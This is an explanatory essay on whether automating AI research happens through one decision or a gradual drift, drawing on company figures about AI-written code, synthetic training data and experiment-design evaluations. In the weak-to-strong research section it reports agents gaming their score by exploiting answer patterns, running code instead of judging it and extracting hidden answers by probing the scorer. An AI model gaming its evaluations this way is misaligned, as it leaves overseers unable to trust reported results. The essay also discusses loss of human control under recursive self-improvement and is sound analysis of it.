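# Is automating AI research a single decision or a gradual drift?

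## Two pictures of how AI research comes to be automated

The automation of AI research is the use of AI systems to do parts of the work of making and improving AI systems. "AI research" here is short for AI research and development, and covers everything from choosing a question to training a model, testing it and reporting the result. Automation comes in degrees, from a programmer asking a chatbot for ten lines of code to a company's AI systems designing and training their own successors with no human worker taking part. In 2026 the leading companies are somewhere between the two, with AI systems writing most of their code and doing a growing share of the research. People who follow the subject describe the path to full automation differently. Some expect a moment at which humanity must decide whether to let AI build AI. Others see a long series of small handovers, each passing one task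 or choice from a person to a machine, with no such moment.

Jared Kaplan, chief scientist at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes automating AI research as a decision. Landymore, in *Anthropic's Chief Scientist Says We're Rapidly Approaching the Moment That Could Doom Us All*, reported that Kaplan told The Guardian in December 2025 that by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027, humanity will have to choose whether to take the "ultimate risk" of letting AI models train themselves. Kaplan called this "maybe the biggest decision or scariest thing to do". He fears that once people no longer take part in the process, nobody can be sure what the systems are doing or whether anyone still controls them. He thus gives the decision a rough date and a clear definition, whether to remove the last humans from the process. It is much less clear who would make it, since humanity has no procedure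 for such a choice. Kaplan also allowed that AI might stop improving, in which case the choice would never come up, though he does not expect that.

In *Automating AI Research*, a May 2026 issue of his newsletter, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the same company, put the chance of AI research with no humans involved by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. He meant that a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, would train its own successor unaided. If that happens, he wrote, "we will cross a Rubicon into a nearly-impossible-to-forecast future".

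Clark expects this mainly because most of the work is ordinary. On his account, AI advances when people take a system that performs well, make some part of it bigger, repair what breaks and scale up again. Brilliant ideas arrive years apart, and AI systems already do much of the repairing. He gave only a 30% chance for 2027 because he thinks research also needs some creativity and unorthodox insight, which AI systems had not yet shown in a major way. If AI research is not automated by the end of 2028, he would conclude that current methods have a basic flaw that human inventors must fix.

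The Rubicon is an odd image for this because Caesar ordered the crossing, whereas Clark's essay gives the probability of an event and doesn't describe anyone deciding that it should happen.

A month later Clark and Marina Favaro published Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which includes a short timeline of work at the company. From 2021 to 2023 people typed code and documents on laptops. From 2023 they asked chatbots for snippets and pasted them into their editors. From 2025 coding agents (models that can act on a computer over many steps) wrote and edited whole files. By mid-2026 agents ran code themselves and passed hours of work to other agents. In the last entry, "closing the loop" (dated "20XX?"), agents build and train models, and Claude improves Claude. Each stage arrives because the tools have become good enough for it, and no entry is a decision.

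That omission may not mean much, because a timeline of tools leaves out the meetings where people approved them. The same document does describe a choice elsewhere. Anthropic says that the future depends on whether the trend continues and on what people do if it does, and it wants the world to have the option of slowing down. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that the company wants AI developers, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models start to build their own successors. Clark wrote of a Rubicon in May, and the history he co-wrote in June doesn't include one. This doesn't mean he changed his mind, because the two pictures answer partly different questions.

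### The work that changes hands

A frontier model is a very large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers feed the network an enormous quantity of text, and a training procedure automatically adjusts the numbers until the network predicts the text well. They then train it further, on examples of good answers and on tasks whose results a computer can check, until it makes a useful assistant or agent. Developing a model also involves a lot of work besides training, because most improvements to the training method start as small experiments, and many of these fail.

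Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) sorts AI R&D into six categories and more than sixty tasks. Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists the six categories as decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. O\*NET itself is a database of about a thousand American occupations and the tasks in each, but its entry for computer researchers is far too coarse to show what AI has taken over.

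Suppose a team wants its next model to use less computation when reading long documents, and decides to spend the month on this rather than on, say, better arithmetic. A researcher designs a test in which the team takes an existing model, replaces the mechanism that relates every word to every other word with one that relates each word to only some of the others, trains the model briefly, and compares scores. An engineer writes and debugs the code. Somebody watches the training run and, when a machine fails, restarts the training from the last saved copy. The score is lower than before, and the team has to analyse why, because a bad idea and a good idea with a bug in it can produce the same score. Someone then writes a memo telling colleagues whether to use the method in the next large model.

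These phases take very unequal amounts of time. Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, asked eight researchers about their daily work. Planning and forming hypotheses were vital but seemed to take little time, while coding and debugging were just as necessary and took up much of the day, even for senior people. One of the eight had spent at least a month on variants of the sparse mechanism in the example above. Eight interviews from 2024 are a small and by now old sample, but the proportions matter because an AI system could take over most of the hours in a project while people still made nearly all of the choices. The handover would then look almost complete if measured by hours or lines of code, but barely started if measured by choices.

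Epoch AI also rates each task from 0 to 5. At 0, nobody uses AI for the task. At 2, AI assists while a human mostly leads. At 4, AI does most of the task from a high-level request, and a human supervises and approves the work. At 5, AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. Sixty tasks with five steps each make three hundred possible handovers as a laboratory goes from using no AI to being fully automated, and few of them look important enough to discuss at a meeting.

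This arithmetic makes the gradual picture look slightly stronger than it is. The staff at Epoch AI split a task in two whenever they thought AI might automate its parts at very different times, which is partly why the steps are small. AI systems also don't have to go through every step, since agents that can pass results to one another in some other way may never need the memo.

### Recursive self-improvement, in two senses

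The far end of the scale is an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, which Anthropic calls "recursive self-improvement". The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 article "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design a better machine than people can. The better machine could do the same again, leading to an "intelligence explosion" in which "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make.

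The first step of Good's argument is hard to fault, since a machine that outdoes people at every intellectual task would also outdo them at designing machines. But Good started with a machine that already outdoes everyone, whereas the present process starts with systems that help with some of the work. He also gave no reason why each improvement should make the next one easier to find rather than harder, and his argument doesn't involve anyone making a decision.

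The term has since taken on two senses. Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, separates a narrow sense, in which a system rewrites its own workings, from the broad and now common one, in which AI systems do AI research. The narrow sense comes from Yudkowsky's *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008), which gives the example of asking an AI to write a better algorithm than X for storing and retrieving memories. This looks like any other programming problem, but if the AI's own memory runs on X, the problem it is thinking about is also the process that shapes its thinking. Once it finds a better algorithm, it can swap it into itself and take on the next problem with a better mind.

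Lermen argues that present systems do not work like that, because they have no special insight into their own networks. An AI system doing research today curates data, tunes settings and improves training tasks, much as human researchers do, and often works on a model other than itself. In his view, this slows the feedback and makes the very fast takeoff that Yudkowsky expected less certain, though Lermen still expects a substantial speed-up. He also thinks goals may drift further with each generation. A system that understood how its own preferences were stored might be able to preserve them through a rewrite, but one that trains a successor it does not understand has the same trouble its makers had. Lermen thinks people lose control by default in either case.

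The distinction also affects whether there is a single moment at which to make a decision. In the narrow sense, the obvious candidate is the first time a system edits its own workings. The broad sense has no such clear moment, because an assistant that fixes bugs gradually becomes one that runs experiments, and then one that people would call a researcher.

It may even be unclear whether a feedback loop exists. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop of researchers, forecasters and policy experts. To some observers, it says, the use of AI in AI research looks like the early stage of Good's feedback loop, while to others it looks like the move from paper to spreadsheets. Yudkowsky addressed a similar question in 2008, when people told him that chip-making was already recursive because chip engineers use computers. He asked how much the engineers'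 pace would change if their computers were ten years more advanced, or ten years less. He guessed that chips would double in power every seventeen or nineteen months instead of every eighteen, which would make the loop very weak. The same test can be applied to AI research, where the answer depends on how much of the researchers' progress is due to the models.

### Three questions in one

Whether the automation of AI research is a single decision or a gradual drift involves three questions: whether the process moves in small steps, whether something important in the process itself changes at some point, and whether anyone decides. The answers need not go together, though people tend to associate small steps with nobody choosing and a sharp break with a choice.

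A gradual change can still result from a single decision. A water authority that wants to recover the valley floor beneath a lake can open the sluice of an old dam a little further each month for ten years. The lake doesn't become a meadow on any particular day, but the authority chose the whole change before it began. A sudden change can also happen without anyone choosing it, as when the dam bursts in a storm and the lake is gone by morning.

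A process that moves in small steps can also pass an important threshold. Yudkowsky used the example of nuclear fission, in which each neutron that splits an atom releases others that may split more. The reaction depends on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each one leads to. If *k* is 0.9994, the number of neutrons falls to about a four-hundredth of its starting value after ten thousand rounds. If *k* is 1.0006, it grows about four hundredfold. An operator who slides a control rod out at a steady pace moves from the first case to the second without any jolt, but the reaction now sustains itself instead of dying away. Yudkowsky applied *k* to AI only as a metaphor and doubted that equations of this sort could describe a self-improving system. The example does not show whether AI research has such a threshold.

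The workshop participants differed in how they expected automation to proceed, and Toner and colleagues describe four possible courses. In the first, AI systems do an ever larger share of the work, the gains compound, and progress explodes. In the second, AI's share grows just as much, but the gains run out early. In the third, the tasks that AI cannot do limit the pace of progress. In the fourth, people keep finding new kinds of work that only they can do, and remain central even if progress is quick. All four can begin with the same small handovers, so an observer can learn little from the early steps about whether a turning point lies ahead.

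OpenAI has already decided on a goal, which Toner and colleagues note is a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. This resembles the water authority's plan, since the company has chosen its destination even if nobody there ever makes a separate decision about the two-hundredth handover. Kaplan has a different decision in mind, humanity's choice about whether to go there at all. Clark's forecast fits more easily with the dam, since it includes a point of no return that is crossed without anyone ordering it. They could all be right about the same sequence of events. A company might set the goal, hand over the work task by task, and arrive at a model that trains its successor alone, without the rest of the world having made any choice about it.

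## AI in writing code and producing training data

In Epoch AI's list of the phases of AI research, "build" covers writing code and creating datasets. Companies have tracked the handover of coding to AI more closely than that of any other task, and most of the published figures come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. AI systems also produce a growing share of the data used to train other AI systems, but the figures on this are scattered through technical reports and can seldom be combined into a total.

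### From autocomplete to agents that direct agents

Early coding assistants used a language model's ability to predict text to predict code, which is also text. GitHub's Copilot, which appeared in 2021, sent the lines around the programmer's cursor to a model and displayed its prediction of what came next. The programmer could press a key to accept the prediction or keep typing. With chatbots, the programmer still had to copy code and error messages back and forth.

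Coding agents made this copying unnecessary. A small program executes the commands the model issues, such as opening a file or changing a line, and adds each result to the text the model reads before issuing the next command. Once agents could run code as well as edit it, they could detect when a change had broken something and try again before anyone looked at it. An agent can also direct other agents by splitting a job into parts, writing instructions for each agent and collecting the results.

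Programmers see less of the work at each stage of automation. Someone using autocomplete reads every line before it enters the file. Someone using an agent that edits files reads a finished change, and if the agent also runs code, the change has often already passed its tests. When one agent directs others, the programmer may never see the instructions that most of them received. None of these tools required programmers to stop reading the code, but each made reading slow compared with writing.

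According to Anthropic, the number of lines each of its engineers added to the company's code per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer. One employee said they had not written any code themselves for about five months.

### What Anthropic counts

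Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic merged before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. By May 2026 the share was above 80%. Merging means adding a change to the shared code that a company's systems run on, so the figure excludes most throwaway scripts and experiments. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when those are included. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because its attribution method misses some of Claude's lines and because other programs automatically generated some of the remaining code.

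Claude's share of lines of code gives a trivial line the same weight as one that took a week of thought. It also doesn't show who decided what the code should do. One engineer may specify a change down to the variable names, while another may ask only for the program to run faster, and the lines count as Claude's in both cases.

The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. (Anthropic also gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025, which can't produce exactly the same multiple because output was already rising in 2025.) Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though they did not all agree.

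The 80% share and the eightfold increase together show that Claude adds a great deal of code, but not that people at Anthropic write less than they used to. For every line an engineer merged in 2024, an engineer now merges eight, of which Claude wrote at least 6.4. Even if people had stopped writing code altogether, Claude could have replaced only one line of theirs, and the rest of its lines are additional. The remaining 1.6 lines are more than the engineer merged in 2024, though some of them are unattributed lines of Claude's or the output of other programs.

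Some of the additional code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude produced more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times less common in the interface customers' programs use to reach the model. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. That is one person's guess, and it can't be counted as four years saved, because no one was going to take on the job.

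Anthropic also measures how often Claude completes what an engineer asked for. On the most open-ended tasks, in which the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such case, a routine upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tried one setting after another on the running jobs, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option, and confirmed a fix in about two hours. The company estimates that the same work would take a person two to three days.

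Another instance of Claude reads each session and counts it as a success if the agent clearly did the task without needing correction. This grader would miss a fault discovered weeks later, because it would not be in the session. Engineers also choose which tasks to give the agent. As they come to trust it, they may give it harder tasks, or only those it handles well, and Anthropic acknowledges that changes in workload can move the success rate in the short term. A rise of 50 points in half a year is too large for such changes alone to explain, but the 76% describes the tasks that Anthropic's engineers bring to Claude, not software problems in general.

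A more recent example is the code closest to the hardware. In a video that Anthropic made for investors in November 2026, before its shares went on sale, co-founder Tom Brown says that moving Claude to a new family of chips used to take dozens of engineers several months (partial transcript in Willison, 2026). He says that when the company began to use AMD chips, it gave the job to Mythos, one of its strongest models, which got Claude running on them in three days with almost no human help. Mythos wrote or adapted nearly all the kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a particular chip. Brown was addressing people deciding whether to buy shares, and getting a model to run is easier than getting it to run efficiently. Mythos could also adapt code that Anthropic's engineers had written over several years for three other families of chips. Still, it did work that had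 required engineers with a scarce skill.

### What OpenAI counts

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running. Before June, the agents' total was still below the human total.

OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent workdays for each human day measures how long agents run, not how much useful research they produce, as The Rundown AI pointed out. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, misread it as more than three days of research output. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end still adds a full workday to the count. Since 3.1 eight-hour workdays come to just under 25 hours, the average is roughly what OpenAI would get if each researcher kept a single agent running day and night. In practice, some researchers run many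 at once, and the count includes agents that other agents started.

Spending is just as uneven. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 a day of inference, the computation needed to run a model, while those at the 90th percentile were using more than $7,000. Both amounts are based on the prices OpenAI charges customers, and its own costs are not public. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

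On Willison's reading of OpenAI's chart, the median researcher's use of agents was close to zero in February, about $50 a day in April and $150 in June, then climbed steeply from late July to about $600 in late August. He guesses that the steep climb began when staff gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, the median researcher's use quadrupled within about a month because a better model had arrived, and nobody at OpenAI had to decide that researchers should delegate four times as much.

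In January, the agents spent most of their effort on research and infrastructure code. By August every kind of use had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs. High-level planning remained a minimal part of what the agents wrote. OpenAI also found that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

Handovers of this kind also change how colleagues work together. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers with experiments that wouldn't run. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal channels for technical questions also declined. An employee quoted by Anthropic described the older arrangement as an economy of small favours, in which asking for help with a script left people slightly indebted to each other and slightly more aware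 of each other's work. Claude is faster and nobody owes it anything, but the employee counted each request to it as a lost chance to work with someone. Taking a question to an agent instead of a colleague passes a piece of the work from a person to a machine, though nobody would think of it as a step in automating AI research.

### What Google counts, and AlphaEvolve

Google says AI generated 25% of its new code in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% by April 2026, with engineers reviewing and approving it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by* and EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* reports that the company was by then moving from tools that complete code to agents that plan and carry out whole tasks. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said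 that agents and engineers together had finished one complex code migration six times faster than engineers alone could have a year earlier.

Google's 75% covers code for everything from maps to advertising, so it does not measure AI research. It also cannot be compared with most other percentages. Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, asked 1,149 technology professionals about 2025, and their average estimate was 42%, including code that AI had "significantly assisted" as well as code it had generated. DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* (2026) averages what developers at more than 500 organisations reported for the first quarter of 2026. Those are guesses by the people doing the work, whereas Anthropic uses an automatic method to attribute merged lines. Differences in method probably do not fully explain the gap between 30% and 80%, which suggests that AI writes a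 far larger share of the code at AI companies than at ordinary organisations.

Fraga (2026), in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*, reports Pichai saying in October 2026 that the share of AI-written code was no longer a relevant measure at Google, which now tracks productivity and quality. This is reasonable, since a share already at 75% has little room to rise even if the work keeps changing, but outsiders lose a figure they could track from year to year.

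Google also has the clearest early case of a model improving its own training. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on the company's Gemini models. An engineer supplies a program and an automatic test that scores it. Gemini proposes changes, the system runs and scores each new version, and the best versions go into the next request to Gemini, so good changes accumulate. One program Google's engineers supplied was a kernel for multiplying large matrices, an operation that takes up much of the time in training a model. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide the matrices into blocks, which made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

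Sacra's *Automating research feedback loops* cites this as a practical demonstration of AI research feeding back into itself. It literally was one, since Gemini had sped up the training of Gemini. But the gain was only 1%, which would shorten a hundred-day training run by one day, and people had chosen the kernel and written the test. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the agent's effects across many fields, which by then included genomics and power grids, according to Sacra.

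Google's more recent statements are harder to reconcile. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's October safety report on a new model, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, but it did find that some components of the research were being automated with humans still involved. At the end of November, Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind attributed Gemini's advances to recursive self-improvement, meaning in this case a process under human supervision. It also reported that agents controlled part of the computing power used to develop the next Gemini models. Both accounts may be accurate, because a company can let agents manage some of its computers without greatly speeding up its research as a whole. But deciding how to use computing power goes beyond writing code to someone else's specification, and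 a measure of AI-written code would not capture this change.

### How models came to write what other models learn from

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that synthetic data (data generated by AI) is becoming steadily more important in AI research. The earliest example they cite is Constitutional AI, a method that Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published in December 2022.

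At that time, companies turned a raw language model into an assistant by paying workers to pick the better of two replies to the same question. They trained a second model to predict these choices, then trained the assistant to produce replies that the second model would score highly. The method needed a great many comparisons, and workers who compared replies to harmful requests had to read unpleasant material all day.

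Bai and colleagues used a model instead of human workers to compare answers for harmfulness. They wrote a short list of principles, called the "constitution". In the first stage, the model answered harmful requests, criticised each answer using one of the principles, and rewrote it. The team then trained the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model read pairs of answers and chose the one that better fitted a principle. The team used about 183,000 of these comparisons, together with about 135,000 human comparisons about helpfulness. AI therefore made more than half of the comparisons, while people still chose the principles and judged helpfulness.

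In 2015 Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described distillation, which trains a small "student" network to reproduce the outputs of a large "teacher". This gives better results than training the student on the original data alone. With language models, the teacher's written answers can be enough. In 2023 a Stanford group paid OpenAI less than $500 to have one of its models write 52,000 instructions and answers, then used them to turn a small Meta model into an assistant called Alpaca. Companies now guard against others copying their models this way. In documentation for Claude Fable 5 quoted by Willison, Anthropic lists distillation attempts, along with cybersecurity and biology, among the things it has safeguards for.

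Reasoning models write out long chains of steps before they answer, and as these models spread, the steps became as valuable for training other models as the answers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) counts dataset creation among the things AI can already do, and refers to the paper on DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January 2025. DeepSeek first trained a model by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer could check. It then had the model write many solutions, discarded the wrong and unreadable ones, and kept about 600,000. It used these, along with some 200,000 examples of other kinds, to train the final R1 and to teach reasoning to six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families. A company could hardly have paid people to write hundreds of thousands of long solutions, so this data probably would not have existed without AI.

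Models also write some of the text used in other models' initial training. The technical report on Qwen3, a family of models that Alibaba released in 2025, describes a training set of 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Earlier Qwen models extracted text from scanned documents for this set and wrote trillions of tokens of new material, including textbooks, questions with answers, and code. The report does not give the exact share of model-written material, but even two trillion tokens would be more than 5% of the total.

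The latest addition is the training environment, a simulated workplace in which an agent practises. It contains tools, data, a task, and a program that checks whether the agent has succeeded. DeepSeek's report on its V3.2 model (December 2025) describes how an agent built 1,827 of these environments. Given a type of task, such as planning a trip, the agent collected data from the web, stored it in a database, and wrote tools for searching it. It then set a simple task and wrote a solution and a checking program. If the solution failed the check, the agent revised the solution or the checking program, and once everything worked it made the task harder. This produced 4,417 training tasks. Because the environments are software, an agent that writes their code is also producing what a later model will learn from.

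Training on model-generated data works only if something removes the bad examples. Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that when successive generations of models learn from the unfiltered output of earlier ones, they first lose the rarer parts of the original data and eventually produce nonsense. DeepSeek could filter R1's solutions because mathematics problems have known answers. In the V3.2 environments, the agent also wrote the checks, and people had to rely on the procedure as a whole because there were 4,417 tasks, too many to read individually.

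### Did anyone decide?

Automating coding involved many decisions, but people saw them as decisions about tools. In 2018, X, the experimental laboratory of Google's parent company, started a project called Pitchfork to find out how machine learning could improve coding. In a talk published by Conffab, one of those involved recalled that hardly anyone at Google would listen. Autocomplete and agents later reached AI companies the same way they reached everyone else, as products for programmers. An engineer who installed one to save an hour had no reason to think about successors to the model.

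MobileSyrup (2026) reports that Meta expected 65% of the engineers in one of its divisions to write 75% of their code with AI in 2026. Meta set this target as a deliberate handover of work to AI, but it set it for software engineering and would presumably have wanted the same if its engineers had never worked on AI.

The history of training data bears more directly on the question. Bai and colleagues opened their 2022 paper by saying they would like AI systems to help supervise other AI systems, so they knew they were replacing human judgement, not just saving on wages. They also warned that needing less human feedback makes it easier for developers to release systems that people have not thoroughly observed. Still, they presented the method as a way to make an assistant harmless. People who later used models to write textbooks or build environments mostly treated the choice as a matter of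 cost and quality.

When OpenAI announced in autumn 2025 that it had decided to build an automated researcher, AI was already writing half of Google's new code. By June 2026 Anthropic was also treating help with AI research as something it could allow or refuse. According to the documentation of Claude Fable 5, as quoted by Willison, Anthropic would quietly make Claude less effective for anyone who asked it to help build frontier models, because recent models could accelerate their own development. Researchers protested and the company withdrew the policy. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, argued that a company that wanted to slow recursive self-improvement should instead stop using its best model for its own research and let everyone else use it. The restriction had applied only to outsiders, while Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged.

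## AI in designing experiments and judging results

A researcher who delegates coding still has to decide which experiment to run and whether to believe the result. Epoch AI's list of phases puts these choices under "design" and "analyse", and the choice of project under "decide". AI systems now do some of this work too, and their performance depends heavily on how much of the task people have specified beforehand. The best models far outdo a skilled person when people have fixed the goal and the scoring rule, but models do little better than chance at picking the more promising of two research proposals.

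### Speeding up a fixed program

Anthropic gives each model it releases the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The new version must still pass the original correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

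The size of the speed-up depends on how wasteful the starting code was, so this result doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its models 52 times faster. Code that engineers have already tuned leaves much less room for improvement. AlphaEvolve, for example, improved a kernel at Google by 23%. Anthropic recommends comparing the models with each other and with the person, and ignoring the absolute multiple. The comparison with the person is incomplete, because Anthropic reports how long a researcher needs to reach a fourfold speed-up but not how far the same researcher would get in a week. Still, a rise from 3 to 52 on the same code within a year is strong evidence that the models improved at this task.

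Before the test began, people made all the decisions that required judgement. They chose the code, defined improvement as a shorter running time, and wrote the checks that stop a model from making the code faster by breaking it. Under these conditions, a model can try many bad ideas and still succeed, because the good ones can be identified by timing the code.

Reproducing published research is similar, because the right answer is known in advance. In CORE-Bench, a model gets the code and data behind a paper and must reproduce its results. According to Anthropic, models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the benchmark fifteen months later.

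### An open problem with a score

In April 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which agents had to come up with the ideas as well. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 the open AI safety problem of how to train a strong model using only supervision from a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people who will one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

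Both were small Qwen models, the strong one about eight times the size of the weak one, and they had to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. A strong model trained on the weak model's answers, including its mistakes, may do no better than the weak model, while one trained on correct answers does as well as it can. A method's score is the share of the gap between these two results that it recovers. For example, if the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model trained on correct answers is right 80% of the time, a method that gets the strong model to 75% without the correct answers recovers three quarters of the gap and scores 0.75.

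Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of agent time at a cost of about $18,000. They proposed hypotheses, ran experiments, analysed the results, and posted their findings to a shared forum. One of their methods used the strong model's internal arrangement of the training examples. It gave higher scores to examples whose labels matched those of their neighbours, presumably because a wrong label tends to stand out, and trained on the best-scoring half. This recovered 75% of the gap, and Wen and colleagues say the idea struck them as alien.

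The human score is a weak baseline. Two people working eight-hour days for a week put in about 112 hours, a seventh of what the agents used, and they were adjusting known methods rather than looking for new ones. The agents also had the researchers' code to start from. But at $22 an hour, extra agent time is cheap enough that a laboratory with this kind of problem could easily buy it.

People had chosen the problem and the scoring rule. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the project, explains that they picked this problem because it has a single objective measure of success, which most problems in AI safety lack. People also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point about a sentence long, such as changing the weight of different examples in the training data. Without these hints, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less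 progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the researchers had. More detailed guidance made the agents perform worse. When they had to follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing, they ran full experiments on untested assumptions, whereas agents without a prescribed workflow checked the assumptions on a small scale first.

The agents' best method also worked on two kinds of task they had not seen, recovering 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on code. Their second-best recovered 75% on mathematics but made the strong model worse on code. The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and it improved the results by half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. Anthropic describes the method used in this test as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one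 that had scored 0.78. They suspect the improvement was small because they used a simple version of the method. They also found that the agents' ideas tended to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they were working with. This is a serious limitation because a company runs small experiments mainly to learn what will work on a large model.

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On the mathematics tasks, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the strong model to choose it, ignoring the weak model. On coding tasks, where the strong model was meant to judge whether a program worked, agents ran the program instead. Agents could also extract the hidden correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and when they patched the tasks,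 the agents found new ones. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught and concluded that the bottleneck in such research is moving from having ideas to designing evaluations.

### Choosing what to try next

Those agents could submit as many attempts as they liked. A researcher whose next experiment will occupy thousands of chips has to choose more carefully. People in the field call the ability to choose well "research taste", or research judgement, and it includes knowing which problems matter and which results to trust.

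Anthropic tested how well Claude models choose the next step in research. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour, drawn from sessions in early 2026 in which its researchers used Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. Several Claude models read the session up to that moment and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could also see how the session ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

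The 64% overstates how well Mythos would do in ordinary work, because Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher went wrong. Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, and there the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. This is some evidence that the judge does not simply favour other Claudes. Roughly, the two rates imply that Mythos would win more than half of all comparisons only if researchers erred at more than two thirds of such moments, and few researchers are that bad. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence of progress, because the models faced the same moments, although with only 129 of them chance could account for several of the 13 points.

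In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models and experts the same problems from the start. They keep their eight tasks secret so that no model can train on them, but they published a similar task that they did not use. The published task is to select the best 500 million tokens for training a small model from about five billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages. The text includes 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu, and every language counts equally in the score. Whoever attempts the task has to decide how many times to repeat the Zulu text, and how to remove spam and cookie notices without losing too much else.

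In TasteVal, the model or expert only describes each experiment in words. A coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the result, so differences in programming skill hardly matter. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100, a chip widely used for AI. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, paid them to read up on the subject first, and barred them from using AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts tried each task, and models are compared with the better attempt. If a model needs 20 hours of computation to reach a score that took the expert 40, it is twice as efficient.

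By this measure, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so it is clearer that the model was ahead than by how much. The model refused one of the eight tasks, but leaving that task out for everyone hardly changes the result. The average attempt cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no visible acceleration. Recent models therefore reach an expert's result much sooner than their predecessors did, but the best result they can reach in 40 hours has improved more slowly. Models have also gradually become better at predicting how an experiment will turn out, which would make running it unnecessary.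 When the best models were shown descriptions of 1,173 experiments, their accuracy was about halfway between that of simply repeating the previous score and the limit set by random variation.

Models were also worse than experts at telling whether a result meant anything. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied from run to run, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. Four tasks are too few for a firm conclusion, and the experts had worked with the rule, so they might have done worse without it too. Opus 5.0 usually responded sensibly by building its own test set, often from public data that resembled what it guessed the hidden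 test would contain. The older Opus 4.5 mostly split its test set off from its training data, and its scores on that set often predicted its real scores poorly.

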